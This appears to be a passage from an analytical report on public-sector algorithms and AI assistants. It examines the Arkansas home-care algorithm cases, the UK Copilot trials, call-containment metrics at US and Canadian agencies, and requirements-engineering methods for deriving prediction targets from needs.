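The courts repeatedly ruled against Arkansas, but on grounds that had little to do with whether people were getting enough care. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a federal court held in November 2016 that the state's letters did not properly explain why it was cutting people's hours. The state rewrote the letters and resumed using the algorithm, and Dobbs faced another cut.

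In February 2017 a state judge temporarily stopped the department from reassessing seven plaintiffs and reducing their hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November. In May 2018 the same judge barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone because it had adopted the rule without giving the public proper notice of the change. The ban would last only until the department adopted the rule correctly. Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that the judge found the department in contempt a week later for violating the order, a finding the state Supreme Court overturned.

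Legal Aid wanted nurses to set the hours again, at least temporarily. The federal Medicaid agency refused, saying it would not approve a method as subjective as professional discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. In 2019 the state changed to another assessment tool, which sorts people into tiers. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, by a lawyer who fought the earlier system, reports that the new tool classed 30 per cent of people on the programme as entirely ineligible. The next lawsuit, also about procedure, concerned benefits that stopped before people's appeals were heard. The state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle it, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

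In Australia the legal question was much closer to the question of validity, because the legislation specified actual fortnightly income. Once lawyers compared averaging with that text, the mismatch was plain. Arkansas had no equivalent rule for how many hours of help a person with cerebral palsy needs. Judges there could require the state to explain its number and adopt it openly, but the number could still be too low.

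### Where the Arkansas algorithm came from

Arkansas is the closest of the three to technology-first scoping, since it took an assessment tool it already used for eligibility and put it to a new use. But the state also gave a reason that didn't depend on the tool, saying that nurses' decisions were open to favouritism and arbitrariness. Beneficiaries replied that there was no evidence of such bias in Arkansas. Still, if two people with the same disabilities were receiving very different numbers of hours, the one with fewer would have what Bradshaw called a comparative need, and a consistent method could help that person.

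The evidence that Arkansas was trying to save money is mostly indirect. Lecher writes that rising needs have led states to look for ways to contain costs, but this is not evidence of a budget target in Arkansas. Cutting home care could also increase total spending. The department estimated that the average total cost of serving someone was $18,170 in ARChoices and $50,100 in a nursing facility or other institution. Home-care services specific to the programme made up $8,504 of the ARChoices figure. Cutting those services by a fifth would save about $1,700 per person, but the state and federal governments together would lose money if one in 19 of the people affected moved into an institution as a result. This comparison is rough because people in institutions often need more care to begin with.

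If the brief had been to give each person enough help to live safely at home, the state could still have used the 23 groups as a first estimate, which might have been useful, especially if nurses really were inconsistent. But it would have had to check whether people could manage on their group's hours before treating that number as final. It would also have had to find out how many hours people in each group needed, instead of relying on figures whose source it could no longer produce.

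A tool that a state builds itself can also go wrong. Idaho built its own formula for allocating money to severely disabled people, and in about 2011 some people's funding fell by as much as 42 per cent. A court case revealed that the state had started with deeply flawed data, thrown most of it away, and built the formula on what was left. The state had at first refused to disclose the formula because it considered it a trade secret.

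### What inquiries leave out

None of the three systems began with a precise statement of what claimants needed, so they provide no direct comparison between need-first scoping and the alternatives. They do show that a savings target can keep a proxy in use without any enthusiasm for new technology. Dividing an annual income by 26 is simple arithmetic, and automation let the department apply it to hundreds of thousands of people without first obtaining their payslips.

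Because inquiries begin only after somebody has noticed harm, they can't show how often savings-first or technology-first projects go wrong. They may also miss a larger share of the failures in one group than in another. Suppose agencies run 50 savings-first systems and 50 need-first systems, and ten in each group serve a harmful proxy goal. The ten savings-first systems mostly demand money or cut services, and five of them lead to an inquiry. The ten need-first systems mostly overlook eligible people, who may never learn that a system existed, and only one leads to an inquiry. A reader of the inquiry reports would find five savings-first failures for every need-first one, although the failure rate is 20 per cent in both groups.

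An inquiry can also reach the wrong answer. Anyone counting official findings in mid-2017 would have recorded Robodebt as lawful because of the Ombudsman's report.

The number of failures is unknown even when the number of systems is roughly known. Lecher reported in 2018 that nearly half of US states used interRAI's tools in some kind of health setting. KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (September 2026) summarised an NBC News report that nearly 900 Nebraskans with developmental disabilities had lost funding for daily care after the state adopted an interRAI assessment. Ohio and Indiana were also introducing it. Dividing the number of states with publicised cuts by the number that use the tools would not give a failure rate. A cut doesn't prove that the assessment misjudged someone's needs, and a state without publicised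 cuts may have been giving people too little help from the start.

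## Government trials of ready-made AI assistants

Robodebt's formula and the Arkansas algorithm each had one purpose, but the buyer of a general-purpose AI assistant decides what it is for. The supplier trains the model before any particular office has thought of a use for it, so the office never chooses a target variable.

If the invented benefits office buys an assistant to answer questions about the rent supplement, it still makes choices that can produce a proxy goal. Somebody writes the assistant's instructions, such as "answer briefly and only from the published guidance". Brief answers save time, but may leave out the condition that decides whether a family qualifies. Somebody also picks a test set, perhaps the hundred questions that callers asked most often last year, which leaves out anything that families who never called would have asked. The manager then wants a measure of success,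 and may choose the number of calls that end without involving a member of staff because the phone system already counts them.

Before training a model on past cases, an office should ask what would represent the need. If it is buying a ready-trained model, it should ask this before purchase and configuration, while it can still compare the assistant with a shorter form or more staff. The office can easily change the instructions later, but by then it is asking how to use the assistant and no longer whether it needs one.

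### Twenty-six minutes a day

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial with a technology-first start. From October to December 2024, 20,000 employees of 12 UK public bodies had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The organisers wanted to learn what value such a tool would bring, and defined value as improvements in efficiency, task completion rates and user satisfaction. These measures all describe the work of civil servants. The trial did not measure whether people waiting for a decision from one of these bodies also benefited.

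Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey that asked them to estimate how much time Copilot saved them each day. They chose from ranges that went from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The researchers counted the top range as 60 minutes and used the midpoint of each of the others, which gave an average of 26 minutes a day.

The people who answered were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2 per cent of them had not used it at all, whereas usage data showed that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't answer saved no time, the average saving across all 20,000 licences would be about 9 minutes. That is surely too low, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the missing answers.

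The Government Digital Service concluded that Copilot could save significant time, but acknowledged that it could not identify how people had spent the time they saved. The minister who announced the findings to the UK Parliament (2025) called the trial "a landmark government AI experiment" with "a robust methodology".

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, also evaluated its own 1,000 licences. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), analysts asked users to keep a diary for a week, and 300 did. For each task, users recorded how long it took with Copilot, how long they thought it would have taken without it, whether they used the result, and whether they would have done the task anyway. If someone discarded the result, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted the time as a loss. This turned an average saving of 1.5 hours per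 image-generation task into a loss of half an hour. The saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6, but the saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

Even after these deductions, the tasks in the diaries add up to roughly 600 hours saved by 300 people in a week, or about 25 minutes per person per working day, which almost matches the cross-government figure. The two evaluations differed more on the value of the time saved than on the amount.

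| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Use | About 80% of licence holders at least once in 30 days | 64% in an average week, 30% on an average working day |
| Satisfaction | 7.7 out of 10 | 72% satisfied or very satisfied |
| Time saved | Users' estimates | Users' estimates, less discarded results and extra tasks |
| Output | Users' opinions | Users' opinions, plus 11 people observed on set tasks |
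| Conclusion | Potential for significant time savings | Small time savings, with no robust evidence of higher productivity |

The observed tasks show why measuring only time can mislead. Analysts timed people working with and without Copilot, and a marker who did not know who had used it scored their work for accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
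|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot saved nearly eight minutes on making slides, but the slides were much less accurate, and somebody would have had to correct them. Data analysis took longer with Copilot, although people recorded a saving in their diaries. Each group had only two or three people, so differences in skill could explain any of these results. AI assistants have also improved greatly since 2024, so the scores are out of date, but counting minutes saved is still a poor measure of success because it leaves out accuracy and the time needed for corrections.

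The department's finding on productivity is weaker than it sounds, because productivity was not a key aim and the analysts collected little data on it. Colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement, but only six were interviewed. Some users said they spent the saved time on more valuable work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. A walk may well meet an employee's need, but probably not the need the department bought the licence to meet.

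The department gave about 300 of its licences to randomly chosen staff, so it could have run a better test by comparing their work with that of staff the draw did not select. But it collected comparable data from only a handful of non-users.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey responses from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users, adjusting for differences in job, background and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. When users estimated their own savings directly, 30 per cent chose more than an hour, 33 per cent chose 30 to 60 minutes, and 27 per cent chose less than 30. Averaging those answers by the Government Digital Service's method gives about 37 minutes. The two questions differ, so exaggeration may not explain the whole gap between 37 and 19, but the gap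 is a reason to doubt averages that have no comparison group.

The lower figure is also self-reported. Staff volunteered or were nominated for licences, and nobody measured their work before the trial. The trial could show little about claimants because the department, which pays benefits, gave Copilot only to central-office staff, not jobcentre staff.

### Calls that end without staff

Another convenient measure for an assistant that deals with the public is containment, the call-centre term for the share of calls that end without reaching a member of staff. A call counts as contained whether the caller got what they needed, gave up, or decided to try again later. Auditors in the United States and Canada have examined how three agencies counted such contacts. The assistants in their reports mostly give prepared answers and are less flexible than the latest language models, but containment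 would be just as ambiguous for a more capable assistant.

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, counted them as needs met. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025) covers the agency's national phone line in the year to September 2025. The line's automated services include a chatbot that answers 74 common questions.

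| How the call ended | Calls | Counted as "served" | Survey asking whether the issue was resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| With automation only | 34.7 million | Yes | No |
| With an employee | 33.1 million | Yes | Yes |
| Abandoned, including failed callbacks | About 23 million | No | – |
| With a busy message | About 3 million | No | – |

In the survey, 87 per cent of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. But the survey did not go to people who dealt only with automation, who made up just over half of those "served". Even if 87 per cent is right for everyone who reached an employee, the share of "served" calls that resolved the issue could be anywhere from about 42 to 94 per cent, depending on the automated ones. The "served" total also counts calls, not people, so someone who got a useless automated answer and rang back to speak to an employee could count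 twice.

Until April 2025 the agency counted automated responses instead of calls, so one caller with two questions counted as two calls. The auditors considered the automated figures accurate from May onwards. It is unclear whether the agency corrected the earlier months in its annual total.

The number of people the Social Security Administration counted as "served" rose by about 27 million in a year, or 65 per cent. Calls handled by automation rose by about 31 million, from roughly 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million. If the unaudited figures for the previous year are right, employees answered about 4 million fewer calls. In a letter to Senator Collins, the agency reported that the total number of callers served by its field offices had also risen, by 18.7 per cent between the first and last periods it compared, but the number served by staff had fallen by 20 per cent.

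The agency's headline measure of waiting, "average speed of answer", has a similar weakness because it counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. For example, if 20 callers hold for 65 minutes and 80 accept a callback, the average is 13 minutes, however long the callbacks take. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) gives similar real figures for June 2025, with an average speed of answer of 13.3 minutes and an average wait of 64.5 minutes for people who stayed on hold.

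The inspector general's auditors nevertheless concluded that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved. The Social Security Administration announced this conclusion in a press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). The auditors had recalculated the figures from call records, which shows that the agency followed its own definitions but not that "served" is a valid measure of whether callers got what they needed.

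Some of the improvement was real. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the average time on hold fell from 51 minutes to 19, and the average callback wait fell from 1 hour 49 minutes to 1 hour 2 minutes. Automation may have helped by taking simple questions away from staff. But in July the agency also began moving about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the phone line, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 that month. The auditors did not examine how this affected field-office visitors. According to The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* (2026), the agency's commissioner reported an average wait of under 5 minutes in May 2026, but critics questioned what the figures show.

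At the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a label for completed chats was itself ambiguous. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's tax inspectorate, covers the chat service for people with unpaid tax or missing returns. An automated chatbot deals with them first and can pass them to an employee. When a chat with an employee ends, the employee picks a code. One option, "resolved or deflected", includes both people who got an answer and people the employee referred to another part of the IRS.

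Even with this generous definition, only 46 per cent of the live chats in 2023 and 2024 counted as resolved. Leaving out people who gave up before reaching an employee, as the IRS did, would raise the figure to 58 per cent. Neither figure is reliable, because the agency's records showed one employee handling 603 chats at once on a system that allows three. The IRS made live chat permanent in June 2025 without performance measures or an assessment of whether it worked, although a 2018 law already required federal agencies to design digital services around users' needs.

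*Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, reports that in 2024–25 the tax agency sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering callers the option of speaking to an employee. The agency counted these calls as "accepted". Accepted calls rose by 25 per cent in a year, while calls answered by staff fell by 17 per cent. The agency also reported that 77 per cent of callers were satisfied, but its surveys covered fewer than 2 per cent of answered calls and excluded callers who had failed to reach an employee.

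However, when the auditors reached employees and asked general questions about individual taxes, only 17 per cent of the answers were accurate. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) reports that the auditors found Charlie, the agency's rule-based chatbot, was right about a third of the time. If the questions were similar, some people may have been better off with the chatbot. An agency should therefore compare the accuracy of answers in contained calls with the accuracy of its staff's answers, because containment alone doesn't show whether callers got correct answers.

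### Benchmarks that measure something else

An office that wants to test an assistant before buying it could look for a published benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. Many now cover agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps with little supervision. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used a language model to assess more than 1,300 papers from this literature against criteria they derived from research on public administration. A benchmark should:

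- test processes, in which later tasks depend on earlier ones, as they do when an official checks a form before deciding a claim;
- use realistic tasks and data, in realistic proportions;
- cover work that public bodies do, or work under the same legal constraints;
- report what the system costs to run;
- report fairness, for instance whether it performs equally well in different languages.

No benchmark met all five criteria. The largest gaps were in public-sector relevance and in the measures reported. Only eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector, covering subjects such as court administration and climate finance. Cost appeared in 20.7 per cent of papers, fairness in 1.9 per cent, and both in only one paper.

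On a sample that the researchers also labelled by hand, the language model labelled far too many benchmarks as process-based. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that such leniency makes their negative finding safer, but the model's labels were stricter than theirs on public-sector relevance. It marked 15 per cent of the sample as relevant, against their 24 per cent, so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. The main finding probably still holds, because a complete benchmark must report both cost and fairness, and the model's labels for those two matched the researchers' well.

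A benchmark that misses one criterion can still be useful. An office can work out running costs itself, and a general test of whether a model follows a required format is relevant to any office that issues letters. The greater risk is that a buyer treats a high score as evidence that the assistant will meet the office's need. Rystrøm and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers often choose tasks based on technical convenience and available data, much as CarCorp chose credit scores. A buyer who relies on such a score inherits that choice. The benefits office would learn more from testing the assistant on a hundred real enquiries with answers that experienced caseworkers had checked, provided some of the enquiries came from people who don't usually call.

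### What broad access can reveal

A defender of technology-first trials could reply that nobody can list every need in advance, and that people discover what an assistant is good for by using it. The British trials offer some support for this. At the Department for Business and Trade, a user with a hearing disability could relax more in meetings and not worry about missing key details, because Copilot kept a record. Staff who spoke English as a second language described benefits that the diaries had not captured, and one became more ambitious about their career as a result. The Government Digital Service called the effect on users with accessibility needs "an additional insight".

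The statistical evidence for this is weaker than the interview evidence. Neurodivergent staff at the Department for Business and Trade were more likely to recommend Copilot (p = 0.03) and somewhat more satisfied with it (p = 0.10). But the analysts ran 14 such tests across groups with different health conditions, and one or two would probably have produced p-values of 0.10 or below by chance. At least one of the needs was also known before the trial, since one user preferred Copilot to accessibility software the department already provided. In that case, the trial usefully revealed a possibly better way to meet the need.

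Broad access also reveals more about the needs of people who have it than about the needs of people who don't. Giving licences to central-office staff can reveal a policy adviser's trouble with meetings, but is unlikely to reveal why a family never applied for a benefit. To learn about claimants this way, a department would have to give the assistant to claimants, or at least to jobcentre staff, and then record what they tried to do with it.

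The other argument for starting with the tool is that mistakes cost little to correct. To make Amsterdam's fraud model predict something else, the city would have needed new labels and retraining. An office can redirect an assistant by editing its instructions or giving it different documents. In October 2025, the Canada Revenue Agency told a parliamentary committee that its generative chatbot would go from covering 6,000 of the agency's web pages to more than 18,000 by early November (*Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)*, 2025). No classifier in the earlier cases changed its scope that quickly. However, this is evidence of speed rather than cost, and neither agency's auditors compared the costs of the two approaches. Covering more pages also does not guarantee better answers.

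Being easy to correct helps only if someone finds and fixes the faults. Auditors told the IRS in June 2025 that its chatbot had broken links and did not recognise some common questions. The agency began repairs, but a year later TIGTA (2026) still listed the recommendation as open. The Social Security Administration says it reviews transcripts of automated calls and collects comments through its website, which should catch some bad answers. It could learn more by offering people whose calls are automated the survey it already gives everyone else, or by counting how many call again within a week.

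## Requirements methods for deriving the target before training

An agency learns little from counting the minutes an assistant saves, or the calls it handles without passing them to staff, unless somebody has already worked out how those numbers relate to what people need. Software engineers have studied a similar problem for decades in requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system has to achieve before deciding how to build it. Need-first scoping could borrow from its methods, because they describe how to get from a need to something a program can do.

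### When a model meets its specification and the need goes unmet

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997) treats requirements as statements about the environment. According to the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, they use "environment" to mean the part of the real world that matters to the project, and "machine" to mean the computer system that the project will connect to it. Zave has since written that the environment is the only thing that matters for requirements.

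The framework separates three kinds of statement, which Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply to machine learning:

- the requirement R describes how people want the world to be once the machine is in use;
- the domain assumptions D describe how the world is, whatever the machine does;
- the specification S describes what the machine must do.

A specification is good enough if, together with the domain assumptions, it implies the requirement. In symbols,

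D, S ⊨ R,

which means that R is true whenever D and S are both true.

In the invented benefits office, R is that every qualifying family gets the full rent supplement within a month of qualifying. Suppose S is that the program lists every claim whose award a reviewer would alter. S implies R only if the office also assumes that:

- every family the office owes money has a claim on file;
- reviewers alter an award exactly when the family is getting too little;
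- a caseworker who receives a name from the list corrects the payment within the month.

The first two assumptions are false in the earlier figures, where 300 families never applied and reviewers missed 60 of the 100 underpayments. A program could therefore meet S perfectly while R fails. Testing on held-out data can't reveal this, because it compares the program with S, and the mistake is in D. Robodebt had the same kind of fault. Its software averaged income as officials intended, but the assumption of steady earnings was false.

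Zave and Jackson also distinguish two ways to give a term its meaning. A designation explains informally what a basic term refers to in the world, while a definition builds a term formally from other terms. "Underpaid" needs a designation, such as "receives less than the rules allow for the household's actual income and rent". A proxy target is a definition built from database fields. If the team writes "underpaid means that a reviewer altered the award", the second assumption becomes true by definition, so no evidence can show that it is wrong. CarCorp similarly redefined a good lead as one with a credit score above 500.

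### Goals and obstacles

KAOS, a goal-modelling method, helps teams find such assumptions before they cause trouble. Engineers start with a high-level goal and break it into smaller ones until a single person or component can be responsible for each. In Bennaceur and colleagues' example, a self-driving car must let pedestrians cross safely. That goal depends on the perception component detecting the crossing, the braking component stopping the car, and the domain assumption that the crossing is visible.

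The engineers then look for obstacles, conditions that would prevent a goal from being met. Formally, O is an obstacle if D and S together allow a situation in which O holds, and O implies that R is false. Fog is an obstacle to safe crossing because it makes the visibility assumption false. A child who looks too small in the camera image for the model to recognise is another obstacle.

REAL, a framework by Bennaceur and colleagues, uses failures to find obstacles that nobody anticipated. A search program generates situations in which the system might fail, and engineers discard those outside its intended conditions of use. They group the remaining failures into obstacles, then change the data, the model, the rest of the system or the requirement, and search again.

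The researchers tried this on a simulated car with a standard image-recognition model. The model consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger braking, even in clear weather. They compared several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger model | Accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Retraining on 1,000 labelled images of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
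| Retraining on 50 labelled failures | Detection confidence rose by less than 5% |
| Braking gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

The last repair is the most interesting for scoping because it did not change the model. A team that had framed the problem as "improve detection" might never have considered it. But the paper does not report how often the more cautious car braked unnecessarily, which matters because smooth braking was one of the goals.

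Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger model's late braking to its slower processing, which took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

The study is a demonstration and doesn't compare REAL with ordinary debugging. Retraining on pictures of children is a standard repair that many engineers would have tried anyway. The researchers wrote the goals themselves, without involving stakeholders, and took pedestrian detection as the task from the beginning. Obstacle analysis helped them find out when that task was not enough, but they never had to decide what a model should predict.

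### From the benefits office's need to a decision

Each family that qualifies needs to get the full supplement from the benefits office within a month. For that to happen, the family must have a claim on file, a caseworker must work out the right amount, and the payment must go out on time. Each of these smaller goals has its own obstacles. For example, a family may not know about the supplement or may give up on the form, and a caseworker may misread a payslip.

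The office needs to know how common these obstacles are before it chooses a target. Suppose the district has 700 families with claims and 3,300 other low-income households that rent. Staff draw 140 claims and 330 of the other households at random and work out what each should receive. They find 20 underpaid claimants and 30 families who qualify but have not applied, which suggests about 100 and 300 in the whole district. The sampling error is large (roughly 65 to 135 and 200 to 400), but eligible families who have not applied clearly outnumber underpaid claimants. At an hour per household, the review would take one person about three months.

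Next, the office has to name the decision that a prediction would change. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use the term "allocation principle" for the rule that turns estimates into action, such as helping the people with the highest predicted risk until the money runs out. Caseworkers have time to phone 100 claimants and recalculate their awards, so a prediction could help them choose whom to phone. For the families who never applied, the office could post a shorter, partly completed form to all 3,300 households, which doesn't require a model because no one has to be selected.

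### Testing the targets and deciding when to stop

For the phone calls, the office has the same two candidate targets as before. Target A is "a reviewer altered the award" and Target B is "tax records show an underpayment". The office also has a rule that needs no model, which is to phone families whose wages changed recently.

The hand-checked sample now serves as a test of validity. It includes 20 underpaid claimants. Reviewers had changed the awards of only 8 of them, while tax records show an underpayment for 17. This result is enough to reject Target A, even if a model can predict it well. The table compares the options, using the earlier results for the two models and invented results for the rest.

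| Option | Families who would get missing money |
|---|---|
| Phone 100 claimants chosen by model A | about 32 |
| Phone 100 claimants chosen by model B | about 49 |
| Phone 100 claimants whose wages changed recently | about 45 |
| Post the form to 3,300 households | about 60, if one in five qualifying families replies |

The office wouldn't know the phone-call figures this precisely. If it applied each method to the 140 sampled claims and took the top 20, it would find about 10 underpaid families with model B and 9 with the wage rule. A difference of one family is no evidence that the model is better. With a sample of this size, the office can detect a bad target but can't tell which of two methods is better when they perform almost equally well.

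The office should therefore write its stopping rule before it trains anything. Suppose the money for building and running the model would instead pay for 20 more calls, which would find about eight more underpaid families. A sensible rule would be to stop and use the best option without a model unless the sample clearly shows that the model finds at least eight more underpaid families per 100 calls. Model B finds only about four more, so the office would drop it, use the wage rule to choose which families to phone, and post the forms. If the wage rule found only 25 underpaid families per 100 calls, the office would choose the model under the same stopping rule. This rule sets a minimum gain, whereas any improvement on random selection could meet Rotterdam's criterion.

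The sample has to stay out of the training data, and the people who check the households should not know what any model predicted. The sample also has to cover people outside the files, who account for most of the need in this example.

### Eighteen methods, with little help on the learning task

A team looking for a published method to guide this derivation would have trouble finding one. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti et al., 2026) reviews 18 approaches to turning a business problem into a specification for machine learning. The review started with 129 articles and kept those that proposed a concrete, peer-reviewed approach in enough detail to assess. The 18 approaches come from requirements engineering, project management and automated machine learning, and include CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted process for data projects.

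The researchers divided the work into seven stages and rated each approach at each stage. "Strong" meant explicit guidance with a concrete mechanism, "partial" meant the approach mentioned the stage without explaining how to carry it out, and "minimal" meant little or nothing. The averages below count these as 3, 2 and 1.

| Stage | Approaches with strong guidance (of 18) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
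| Framing the problem | 5 | 2.11 |
| Turning goals into decisions or questions | 2 | 1.50 |
| Choosing the learning task | 0 | 1.22 |
| Specifying the data | 5 | 2.22 |
| Adding constraints, such as fairness or privacy | 1 | 1.61 |
| Setting evaluation criteria | 2 | 1.83 |
| Planning for deployment | 3 | 1.61 |

A learning task is a type of problem, such as sorting cases into categories (classification), predicting a number (regression) or finding groups of similar cases (clustering). Fifteen of the 18 approaches list a task or an algorithm among their outputs, but only four give even partial guidance on choosing it. One of the four breaks goals into questions but has no rules for deriving a task from a question. Another, SmartML, selects an algorithm automatically once someone has decided that the task is classification.

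One researcher rated all 18 approaches, and a second independently rated six of them. Their agreement was high, with a weighted kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed by one level on six of the 42 ratings and agreed on every rating for choosing the learning task.

Agreement between two raters doesn't show that the standard was reasonable. The abbreviated criteria for a strong rating at this stage include "algorithm-selection guidance", which SmartML arguably provides. Trabelsi and colleagues rate it as partial because they want guidance all the way from a business question to a task. That standard is right for their purpose, but the finding of "none" depends on reading the criteria strictly. The 14 approaches with almost no guidance are better evidence of a gap.

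Choosing a learning task also leaves the target undecided. "Which claims are underpaid?" is a classification question whether the label comes from reviewers or tax records, so an office could pick the right task and still train on Target A. The hospital could likewise have used much the same technique to predict illness instead of cost. Even perfect guidance at the third stage would not settle the choice of target, which caused most of the problems in these cases.

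To improve guidance, Trabelsi and colleagues suggest keeping several formulations of a problem and comparing them, which would suit the benefits office well. They also propose rules that match questions to tasks and exclude tasks the data can't support, such as supervised learning when no labels are available. They present these rules as illustrations that need testing, but the rule about missing labels would be a risky default. CarCorp lacked labels for what it wanted and responded by changing the question. An office with a firm need could instead pay someone to collect the labels.

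Practical experience with these methods is still limited. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Xavier and colleagues, 2026) reports that people on a Brazilian cybersecurity project liked the early feasibility checks but still struggled to turn machine-learning concerns into requirements.

### When more capacity helps more than better prediction

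The stopping rule compared a model with 20 more phone calls. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, analyse this trade-off in general. They consider an agency that wants to find the worst-off fraction β of a population but can examine only a fraction α, and uses predictions to choose whom to examine. The value of the system is the share of the worst-off people it reaches:

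V = Pr(examined | among the worst-off β).

The agency can raise V by examining more people or by predicting better. The quality of the predictions is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that they explain (unrelated to the requirement R above). The prediction-access ratio compares the two kinds of improvement:

PAR = (gain in V from a small increase in α) ÷ (gain in V from an equally small increase in R²).

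If the ratio is above 1, a small increase in capacity helps more than an equal increase in R². In a simple model with normally distributed outcomes and errors, the ratio is provably above 1 if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, β is between 0.03 and 0.5, and α is no larger than β. The ratio can become very large when capacity is very small. Better prediction helps more when the predictions explain almost nothing, or when they are almost perfect and the agency has just enough capacity to examine everyone in need.

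They tested the theory on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, training a model to predict how long each would stay unemployed. Its R² was 0.15, typical for predictions of this kind. About 15 per cent of unemployment periods lasted more than a year. If an employment office examined the 10 per cent of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment, it would find 28 per cent of these long-term cases. If it examined 25 per cent, it would find 56 per cent. Even with a perfect model, an office that could examine only 10 per cent of jobseekers would find at most two-thirds of the long-term cases, because 10 ÷ 15 is about 0.67.

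The researchers also tried a decision tree with only four levels. Its V was 1 to 8 per cent lower than the complex model's, but the tree fits on a sheet of paper and is easy to explain to caseworkers. An agency could use the money saved by choosing the simpler model to see a few more people.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recommend expanding capacity only if its cost relative to the cost of better prediction is below the ratio. At a ratio of 2, for example, raising α by 0.1 is worthwhile if it costs less than twice as much as raising R² by 0.1. A ratio above 1 doesn't by itself mean that an agency should hire more staff, because raising α by 0.1 means examining another tenth of the population, which may cost far more than raising R² by the same amount.

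The analysis also assumes that examining someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That assumption is reasonable for an offer of job support, but not for a fraud investigation. In Amsterdam, increasing capacity would have meant more needless investigations.

The theory assumes a valid target, because it measures how well the agency predicts the outcome it cares about. In the benefits office, model A's predictions correlate with underpayment at only 0.21, for an R² of about 0.04, while model B's correlate at 0.40, for an R² of 0.16. Switching from A to B therefore takes the office out of the range where predictions explain almost nothing and where improving them helps most. If model A's ranking were no better than chance after its first 100 names, caseworkers would need about 250 calls to find as many underpaid families as they would with 100 calls from model B. Once the target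 is valid, the case for spending on more caseworkers instead of a more complex model becomes much stronger.

### Can people state a need before they know what AI can do?

Critics of need-first scoping object that nobody can fully state a need in advance. Bennaceur and colleagues agree that a complete specification is unrealistic for systems that learn, because the situations these systems will operate in are too varied. The team behind the Brazilian participation platform discovered many of its requirements only during the project. People may also fail to ask for something useful because they don't know it is possible.

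Some design researchers therefore recommend matching known capabilities to needs. This draws on "matchmaking", which Sara Bly and Elizabeth Churchill described in 1999. CMU UXA's *Design of AI Products* explains that in matchmaking, designers start with what a technology can do and look for areas of activity where it would be useful. The original form is technology-first scoping. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version for AI that includes the people with the problem in the search.

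Yildirim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Design Resources to Scaffold the Ideation of AI Concepts*, developed a related approach over four years. They collected 40 common AI features, such as spam filters and medical image analysis, and summarised them as eight general capabilities. They then asked designers to think of new AI features before and after seeing the list. The designers considered more capabilities afterwards, but many of their ideas were still hard to build because they needed a nearly perfect model. The researchers also saw that starting from users' problems, before considering what AI could do, left teams with fewer ideas they could build.

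In the third stage, the designers worked with data scientists and intensive-care clinicians. They showed the clinicians examples of AI that is useful even when only moderately accurate, and asked which needs these might meet. The data scientists judged whether each idea was feasible. The group produced many ideas that seemed easy to build and of medium or high value to the clinicians.

This is promising, but the improvement has several possible explanations. The designers in the second stage had worked without clinicians or data scientists, so adding these experts might alone have produced better ideas, regardless of order. In addition, the measure of success was the participants' opinion of the ideas, not whether a system helped patients.

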